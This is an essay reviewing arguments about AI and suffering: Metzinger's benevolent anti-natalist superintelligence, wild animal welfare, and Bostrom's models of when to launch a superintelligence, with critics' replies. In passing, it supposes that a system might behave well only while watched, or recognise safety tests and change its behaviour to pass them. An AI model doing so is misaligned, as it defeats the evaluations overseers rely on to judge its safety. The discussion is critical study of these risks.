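Taking machines' interests seriously could also require large sacrifices from humans. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* reviews recent books by Birch, Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, who all argue that many animals and artificial beings do or might deserve much more moral consideration than they get. The review warns of radical implications if AI systems soon equal or surpass humans in conscious deliberation, especially if there are many of them and their interests conflict with ours. If each system counted as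 much as a person, a company could copy one until the copies outnumbered humans.

### A compassionate machine that recommends extinction

Even a perfectly aligned machine that did not suffer might reach a conclusion that most people would hate. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that respects human values and that people recognise as better than they are at moral reasoning. Anti-natalism is the view that bringing new people into existence is bad or wrong. The machine reasons its way to this view roughly as follows:

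1. Humans value happiness in all sentient beings.
2. Living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance between good and bad experiences, though self-deception hides this from them.
3. Suffering is more than the reverse of happiness, because it brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control. People already think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a happy person happier.
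4. Reducing suffering is therefore an even higher human value than increasing happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
6. It would be best for future beings on Earth if they never existed.

Metzinger does not predict this. He says anti-natalists generally oppose killing and would rather people stopped having children. He also expects that humans would immediately declare war on the machine, however gently it explained itself.

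It is doubtful that suffering takes priority over happiness just because it is more urgent. A doctor treats a broken arm before offering advice on fitness, but that does not mean fitness can never be worth some pain. The claim about future beings is also odd, because if not existing harms nobody, it benefits nobody either. Anti-natalists need a further argument that the absence of suffering is good even when no one enjoys it, while the absence of happiness is not bad.

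Metzinger thinks we resist the conclusion because of "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our lives, even when living is not in our interest. Natural selection would have produced this tendency whether or not life was good, so our wish to live is poor evidence that life is good. But natural selection also produced our hatred of pain. Metzinger says there are no moral facts beyond our evolved desires and intuitions, so he needs some other reason to dismiss the desire to live while trusting the desire to avoid suffering.

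### The premise that might be false

Metzinger admits the claim that most experience is bad "might be false". His evidence comes from an essay on suffering in which he asks readers to imagine an eternal afterlife made up only of experiences chosen from this life (Metzinger, 2017). He had students record moments at random times during a week, and they judged roughly two-thirds of those moments not worth reliving. But a moment can be not worth reliving just because it is dull, like most bus journeys, without involving any suffering.

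Sotala and Gloor cite contrary evidence from a study of slum-dwellers in Calcutta, who were more satisfied with their lives than outsiders might expect. They add that satisfaction with life differs from how people feel from moment to moment. Metzinger's machine could dismiss both kinds of report as self-deception. But if no report from any living creature could count against the premise, people would have to accept it on the machine's authority.

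The premise might also become false. In what Metzinger calls "Scenario 2", the superintelligence helps people change how their brains work so that their lives contain more good than bad, or so that they move beyond the division between pleasure and pain. This resembles Pearce's programme, but with a machine in charge of the research. A machine that could do this would have much less reason to recommend extinction.

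In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach a machine ethics. If it inferred our values from what we choose, it would never conclude that our wish to live was a bias. If it tried to work out what we would want after careful reflection, its makers would first have to decide how it should resolve our inconsistencies. The machine's conclusion would therefore depend on its makers' choices. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals, which can give meaning even to a life with more pain than pleasure.

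The same facts could therefore lead machines with different ethical premises to different advice:

| Ethical premise | When a peaceful end would be best |
|---|---|
| Preventing any suffering matters more than any amount of happiness | Whenever some suffering would remain, even if most lives were happy |
| Suffering and happiness count equally | Only if future lives would contain more suffering than happiness |
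| Creating a happy life has no value, but creating a miserable one is bad | Whenever some future lives would be miserable, unless the interests of existing people outweigh this |
| Only people who exist now count | Only if it would be best for them |
| Life goals count as well as feelings | Only if the suffering outweighed the goals it would defeat |

Gloor prefers Scenario 2 because people with very different values could support it. He would let them keep some small pains, such as a rock climber's aching muscles, if they considered these part of a good life. A strict negative utilitarian could not call that the best outcome, but might accept it as a compromise to avoid a war with everyone else.

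### Wild animals in a future run by machines

Scenario 2 would leave most sentient creatures on Earth as they are. Metzinger writes that even if every human became a "vegan Buddha", vast numbers of animals would still suffer, and even a superintelligence probably could not free them. His pessimism is surprising, since he imagines such a machine redesigning the human brain. Pearce, who proposes gene drives and nanobots, is more hopeful.

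A superintelligence's values would determine whether it tried to help wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that future beings with the power to help these animals might not care about them, might have other priorities or might fear making things worse. They might also want to leave nature undisturbed, as many people do now. A machine aligned with that preference would protect forests and let the animals in them starve. If people asked it to create ecosystems on other planets, it might spread the same suffering there.

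In notes on his 2025 talks, Pearce also proposes "cosmic rescue missions" to any planets where animals already suffer. He thinks biological humans almost certainly couldn't make such journeys, so only digital AI could. The guide warns that settling space would also give our descendants more power to cause suffering. It recommends encouraging whoever goes to help the animals they find, rather than encouraging more people to go. Distance would make mistakes hard to correct. A machine a thousand light years away would wait two thousand years for an answer from Earth, so its makers would have to get its values right before it left.

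## How to weigh the cost of delay against the risk

Getting a machine's values right takes time, and about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed attempt to weigh those deaths against the danger of launching a superintelligence too soon. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation the danger grows a little every day. Waiting for a better surgeon could make the operation safer, but the patient may die first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas everyone now alive will die without new medicine.

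The paper takes the person-affecting view, so it counts only people who exist now. It also leaves out what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, such as aliens and the moral status of digital minds. He does not say this is the right way to decide. He posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where he told a critic that the person-affecting view might be one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share the decision.

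### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He also assumes that if the launch goes well, medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live about 1,400 years on average. If the launch goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is *p*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds when *p* is below about 97%.

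The general rule uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. If the death rate stays constant at *m*, a person can expect to live another 1/*m* years. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*p* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

If life is equally good in both cases, with *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400, the limit is 97%. If medicine raised the number of years people could expect from 40 to only 60, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

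The formula assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One reader objected that if only billionaires got it, average life expectancy would hardly change. If a tenth of the population lived 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If only one person in a hundred benefited, the limit would be about 25%.

### How long to wait

Launching later may be safer. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk continuously at a rate *k*, from *p*₀ today to *p*₀ exp(−*kt*) after *t* years. Expected remaining life is then

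*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)] / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × [1 − *p*₀ exp(−*kt*)] / *m*₁.

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times life expectancy afterwards.

To find the best moment, compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer. When the risk is *p*, each year of waiting adds *kp*/*m*₁ years of expected life by making the launch safer, as well as the year itself. It costs *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years, because some people die before they can benefit. The gain equals the cost when

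*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If *k* is 0.1, people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about 9.5 years. Launching immediately would give an expected 700 years of life, and waiting would raise this to about 899. But about 21% of the people now alive would die of ordinary causes during the wait, and the launch would still have a 19% chance of killing the rest.

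Bostrom measures safety progress as a percentage fall in risk each year. A fall of 10% a year corresponds to *k* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. His formula for the best launch date,

*t** = (1/*k*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

is the same rule solved for time. It gives a wait of 9.4 years and a risk at launch of 18.6%. His results for other cases include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
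|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint that a reader found by recomputing the table.

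Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is fast, a short wait is enough. If research achieves nothing, waiting only means more people die, so it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk. In the model, stopping is then better only if the risk is above 97%, though most people who learned that safety research was getting nowhere would probably want to stop.

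In this model, redoing the calculation every year doesn't lead to endless delay, which another reader had worried about. The rule sets a level of risk, and research brings the actual risk closer to it every year.

### Other ways to live longer

The argument for hurrying also depends on how quickly people would otherwise die. If ordinary medicine, perhaps with help from weaker AI, raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the same rule with *k* = 0.1 would mean waiting nearly 16 years, until the risk was about 10%. If it raised life expectancy to 400 years, the rule would mean waiting about 34 years, until the risk was below 2%. Weaker AI that slowed ageing would therefore make it less urgent to build stronger AI.

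Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, even before anyone received the treatment, as long as people could expect it. Readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he works through many rates of safety progress. He answered that longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as a reason to start any pause as late as possible. But he thinks nearly superintelligent AI is more likely to raise death rates than lower them at first, because weapons could spread faster than new drugs can get through trials.

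### Discounting and fear of losing what one has

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as a year of life in the near future. If people discount the future by 3% a year, an expected 40 years is worth about 18 years at full value, and 1,400 years is worth about 33. The highest acceptable risk for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to years centuries ahead.

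In the example with a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, because impatient people also dislike postponing a better life. If it would be ten times as good, the wait falls to 4.1 years. But no improvement, however large, would justify launching immediately in this example while the risk was above 34%, because when the possible gain is big enough, surviving to enjoy it matters most.

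Bostrom also allows for the fact that people may value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot. He models this with the function

*u*(*x*) = *x*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ),

where *x* is the discounted amount of good life a person gets, and a larger γ means more caution. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. With life twice as good after launch, this lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4 and reduces the risk at launch from about 25% to 21%.

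Someone with γ = 0.26 is still quite a bold gambler. They would refuse to toss a coin for double or nothing on the value of their remaining life, but would accept if winning multiplied that value by more than about 2.6. I suspect many people would refuse that bet too, especially if their children had to take it as well.

### A short pause once the machine exists

Safety research may speed up once there is a finished system to study, because researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their work. Until then, they have to guess what the dangerous machine will be like. Bostrom therefore separates the time needed to build the system from any deliberate pause before wide use.

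In one set of scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. This cuts the risk by about 30% in the first four months and by about 48% after 1.3 years. If the system is ready today with a 50% risk, and the rate in the five-year period is 5%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the launch would still have about a 26% chance of disaster.

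The same assumptions can favour building the system sooner. Suppose it would normally be ready in ten years, and the risk falls by only 5% a year until then. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to build it now, study it for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. He uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to build quickly and then pause before launch.

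The advice depends on rates that are made up for illustration. Shane Legg argues that safety researchers need concrete designs to study, which gives some support to the idea of a burst. But if the finished system behaves well only while people are watching, having it in the laboratory will help less than Bostrom assumes. Racing to build it could also make it harder to pause, since competitors would finish their own systems at about the same time.

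### Letting tests decide

In another model, the decision-makers do not know how dangerous the finished system is. At first, they consider seven levels of risk equally likely, ranging from 1% to 99% and averaging 50%. They run a test each time research cuts the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test.

Each test result changes the estimated risk. Passing one test would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, even ignoring the improvement made beforehand, because a very dangerous system would probably have failed. Repeated passes lead to an early launch, and repeated failures to a longer wait. In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, testing delays the launch by an average of 1.5 years and cuts the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%,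 which is worthwhile under the model because people benefit sooner.

The value of these tests depends on how reliably they detect danger. The model assumes that a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. A system that recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass could reverse this, so that the most dangerous systems passed most easily. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

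### Who should get priority

The best launch date for a person depends on how long they expect to live. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 0.1 per year, with no discounting. Someone who expects to live another 10 years should want a launch within a month, at a risk of almost 50%. Someone who expects to live another 70 years should prefer to wait about 14 years, until the risk is 12%, though the first person would probably be dead by then.

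Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, and many of them cannot wait. He uses an example to answer the objection that old people have already had their share of life. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30, but there is one dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less so far.

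Another view is that after about 70 years of life, further years add little. This would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom suspects that this view seems attractive because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would cure. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health.

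His argument about the worst off is stronger for the dying than for the poor. A poor child may gain more than a rich one from a successful launch, but she also has decades of life to lose. And if governments could help her now without risking everyone's life, her poverty is a weak reason to take that risk.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom became known for an opposing argument. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered all the people who might live if humanity settled space. Delay would prevent an enormous number of these lives, but extinction would prevent all of them, so someone who counts them should care much more about safety than speed. If the future could last a billion years, for example, raising humanity's chance of reaching it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years.

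We can use the rule for the best launch date to see how much this matters. On the impersonal view, the death of individuals during the wait is still bad, but the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and that a successful launch would remove it. Putting 0.001 in place of *m*₀ and zero in place of *m*₁, with *k* = 0.1 as before, gives a launch at a risk of about 1%. If the risk starts at 50%, that means waiting 39 years instead of 9.5. A high enough chance of destruction from other causes is a reason to launch sooner, even on the impersonal view. If that chance were 1% a year, the wait would be about 17 years and the risk at launch 9%.

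People can give future generations much less weight than themselves and still reach a different answer. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. With a 20% risk that falls 10% a year, the best launch date for themselves is in eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. By my calculation, that reduces the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%.

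Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the person-affecting view is a bad basis for any such decision. He said it would have led earlier generations to risk everything on tiny chances of immortality. He also expected almost any politician to be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and leave later generations with large debts. Together, these examples show that people care about the future of humanity, but not very much. The calculation with a 10% sacrifice suggests that caring a little is enough to justify a considerably longer wait.

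### Consent

A heart patient normally decides whether to have the operation, but a few companies or governments would decide for eight billion people whether to build smarter machines. Haggstrom considers it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He asks for informed consent from only a majority, because he grants that requiring it from everyone on Earth would amount to a ban.

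Haggstrom also thinks Bostrom has misjudged what people want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked, would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He calls it paternalism to answer that they are confused about their own interests, and says he does not favour the kind that offers people longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Polls in which most Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe fit his guess, but respondents were not asked to weigh the risk against a much longer life.

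Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar complaint on LessWrong, saying that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that a sum of life-years leaves out much of this. Bostrom answered that calculating the odds can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from them. He also said that the paper discusses concern for relatives. Young people may want an earlier launch to save their parents, and old people may want a later one to protect their grandchildren. In his view, these concerns roughly cancel out. But they cover only relatives who already exist, and Haggstrom points out that his own concern for future generations has no place in the calculation.

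A worldwide ban also raises a problem of consent, because it would bind dying people who would gladly take the risk. One reader compared the ban to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Another answered that preventing a cure from being invented fails to provide a benefit but doesn't harm anybody. I find the gun comparison too strong for a different reason. A patient who takes an experimental drug risks only her own life, but nobody can launch a superintelligence just for volunteers, so people who want the launch are asking to risk other people's lives too.

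### Killing 97% of humanity for certain

Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk in his model could be the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone dies. A reader noticed that the same formula would then favour killing 97% of people for certain if the remaining 3% could live about 1,400 years each, because the average across everyone, including those killed, would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would consider this monstrous, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, it is better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

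Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models add diminishing returns and consider how benefits are shared. He also said that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. People may care how equal the results are, and a lottery that kills some and spares others makes them very unequal.

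His account of what the model shows is correct. The moral distinction is less convincing, because someone who launches a machine knowing it will probably kill everyone is doing more than letting technology advance. The problem remains in the later models, some of which still imply that launching is the right choice at risks of 20% or more.

Haggstrom suspects that the person-affecting restriction is a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless recommendations as mere results of a calculation. He also blames Bostrom for publishing this analysis while leaving the impersonal one for later. Bostrom had planned to include both but dropped the impersonal part because the paper was getting too long, and he admits he may never write it. I think these complaints are only partly fair. The paper states its restriction plainly near the beginning and again at the start of its conclusion, but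 it includes only the half of the analysis that favours speed.

### How a pause could backfire

The models treat the launch date as something people can simply choose. In practice they would need a way to stop companies and governments from going ahead, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might make things worse:

- A pause might come too early to be useful, and people might then refuse another one when they needed it. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no catastrophe followed, the public might stop listening to warnings.
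- Regulators might add paperwork that slows useful products without making dangerous ones safer.
- Research might move to secret laboratories or less careful countries. If the rules exempted national security, it might move to the military.
- A campaign might convince governments that AI is strategically vital and so intensify their race. If they did agree to stop, some might cheat, and accusations of cheating might lead to conflict.
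- Economic decline might make people more hostile to one another, while the world remained exposed to dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended and people had no time to adapt.
- Enforcement might require an oppressive system of control, or a temporary pause might become permanent.
- The dispute might radicalise some campaigners. AI companies might respond by closing ranks and pushing safety researchers aside.

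Bostrom also mentions possible benefits, such as more money for safety research if governments prefer that to a pause. One reader objected that several entries describe failed pauses, so they are reasons to design a pause well. The reader added that a good pause would cover chips and algorithms too, that the economy had done well before advanced AI, and that controls on nuclear material have not produced global tyranny. These points answer some of the entries well, but governments may still adopt a bad pause because they cannot agree on a good one. Controls on algorithms would also be much harder to enforce than controls on uranium, since a researcher can send an idea in a message.

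The kind of pause matters a great deal. Bostrom most favours one in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority, and it ends when a competitor catches up. Its weakness is that the lead may be only a few months, although under his assumptions four months would be enough for the whole initial burst of safety progress.

A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military or outlive its purpose. A worldwide ban with inspections could cover the military too, but would carry a greater risk of becoming permanent. He also suggests a more limited option: if the United States and China were equally advanced when dangerous systems were about to appear, both could pause large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

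Yudkowsky and Soares want a much longer halt. If they are right that a launch with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, Bostrom's simple model also supports a halt, as long as the risk is above 97%. His models that include waiting also support a delay of decades if safety research is very slow. So the disagreement is largely about how high the risk is and how quickly research can reduce it, and Bostrom does not estimate either.

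### Counting suffering instead of years

Bostrom mentions the widespread suffering of humans and animals as a cost of delay, but his formulas count only years of human life, adjusted for quality. They also require the quality of present life to be positive, so they cannot describe someone in constant agony or a hen in a battery cage. Longer lives could also increase total suffering. If a year after the launch contained as much suffering as a year does now, someone who lived 1,400 years would suffer 35 times as much as someone who lived 40.

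For a strict negative utilitarian, who would not object to a painless extinction, the calculation compares the suffering that continues during a delay with the chance of an s-risk. Let *s* be the amount of suffering in the world each year. Suppose a launch would end all of it, whether by success or by extinction, except for a probability *h* that it leads to a much larger amount, *Z*. If research reduces *h* from its present value *h*₀ at a rate *k*, the expected suffering from launching after *t* years is

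*st* + *h*₀ exp(−*kt*) *Z*.

This is lowest when people launch at *h* = *s*/(*kZ*). With *k* = 0.1, and *Z* equal to a thousand years of the world's present suffering, they should launch once *h* is 1%. If *Z* equals a million years of it, they should wait until *h* is 0.001%, which would take 69 years starting from 1%. So someone who cares only about suffering might want to launch immediately or to wait longer than anybody else in this debate, depending on how large and how likely the worst outcomes are.

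The calculation generously assumes that success would end all suffering, including that of wild animals. If a successful launch left most suffering in place, hurrying would achieve less. The calculation also assumes that research steadily reduces *h*. If near misses in alignment are worse than complete failures, partial progress could raise *h* for a time, and launching then would be the worst choice.

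Outcomes worse than extinction also matter to people who value happiness and long life. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a chance *h* of making them miserable for 1,400 years. If each miserable year is as bad as ten ordinary years are good, launching is better than never launching only if *h* is below about 8%. If each is as bad as a hundred ordinary years are good, *h* must be below 0.9%. Both limits are far below 97%, and nobody knows how to estimate *h* reliably.

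On LessWrong, the user cousin_it argued that such outcomes are quite likely. A few powerful people might align AI with themselves and rule everyone else forever. Another user answered that these people would have no economic reason to enslave anybody once machines worked better than humans. cousin_it replied that the powerful often want to dominate others for its own sake. A third user suggested that Bostrom had left out these cases as "arcane", but permanent tyranny over living people doesn't require aliens or conscious computers.

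Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and says the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be as high as 100% under his assumptions. This follows if survival is always better than death. If the machine kept people alive in misery, their survival would be a reason not to launch it.
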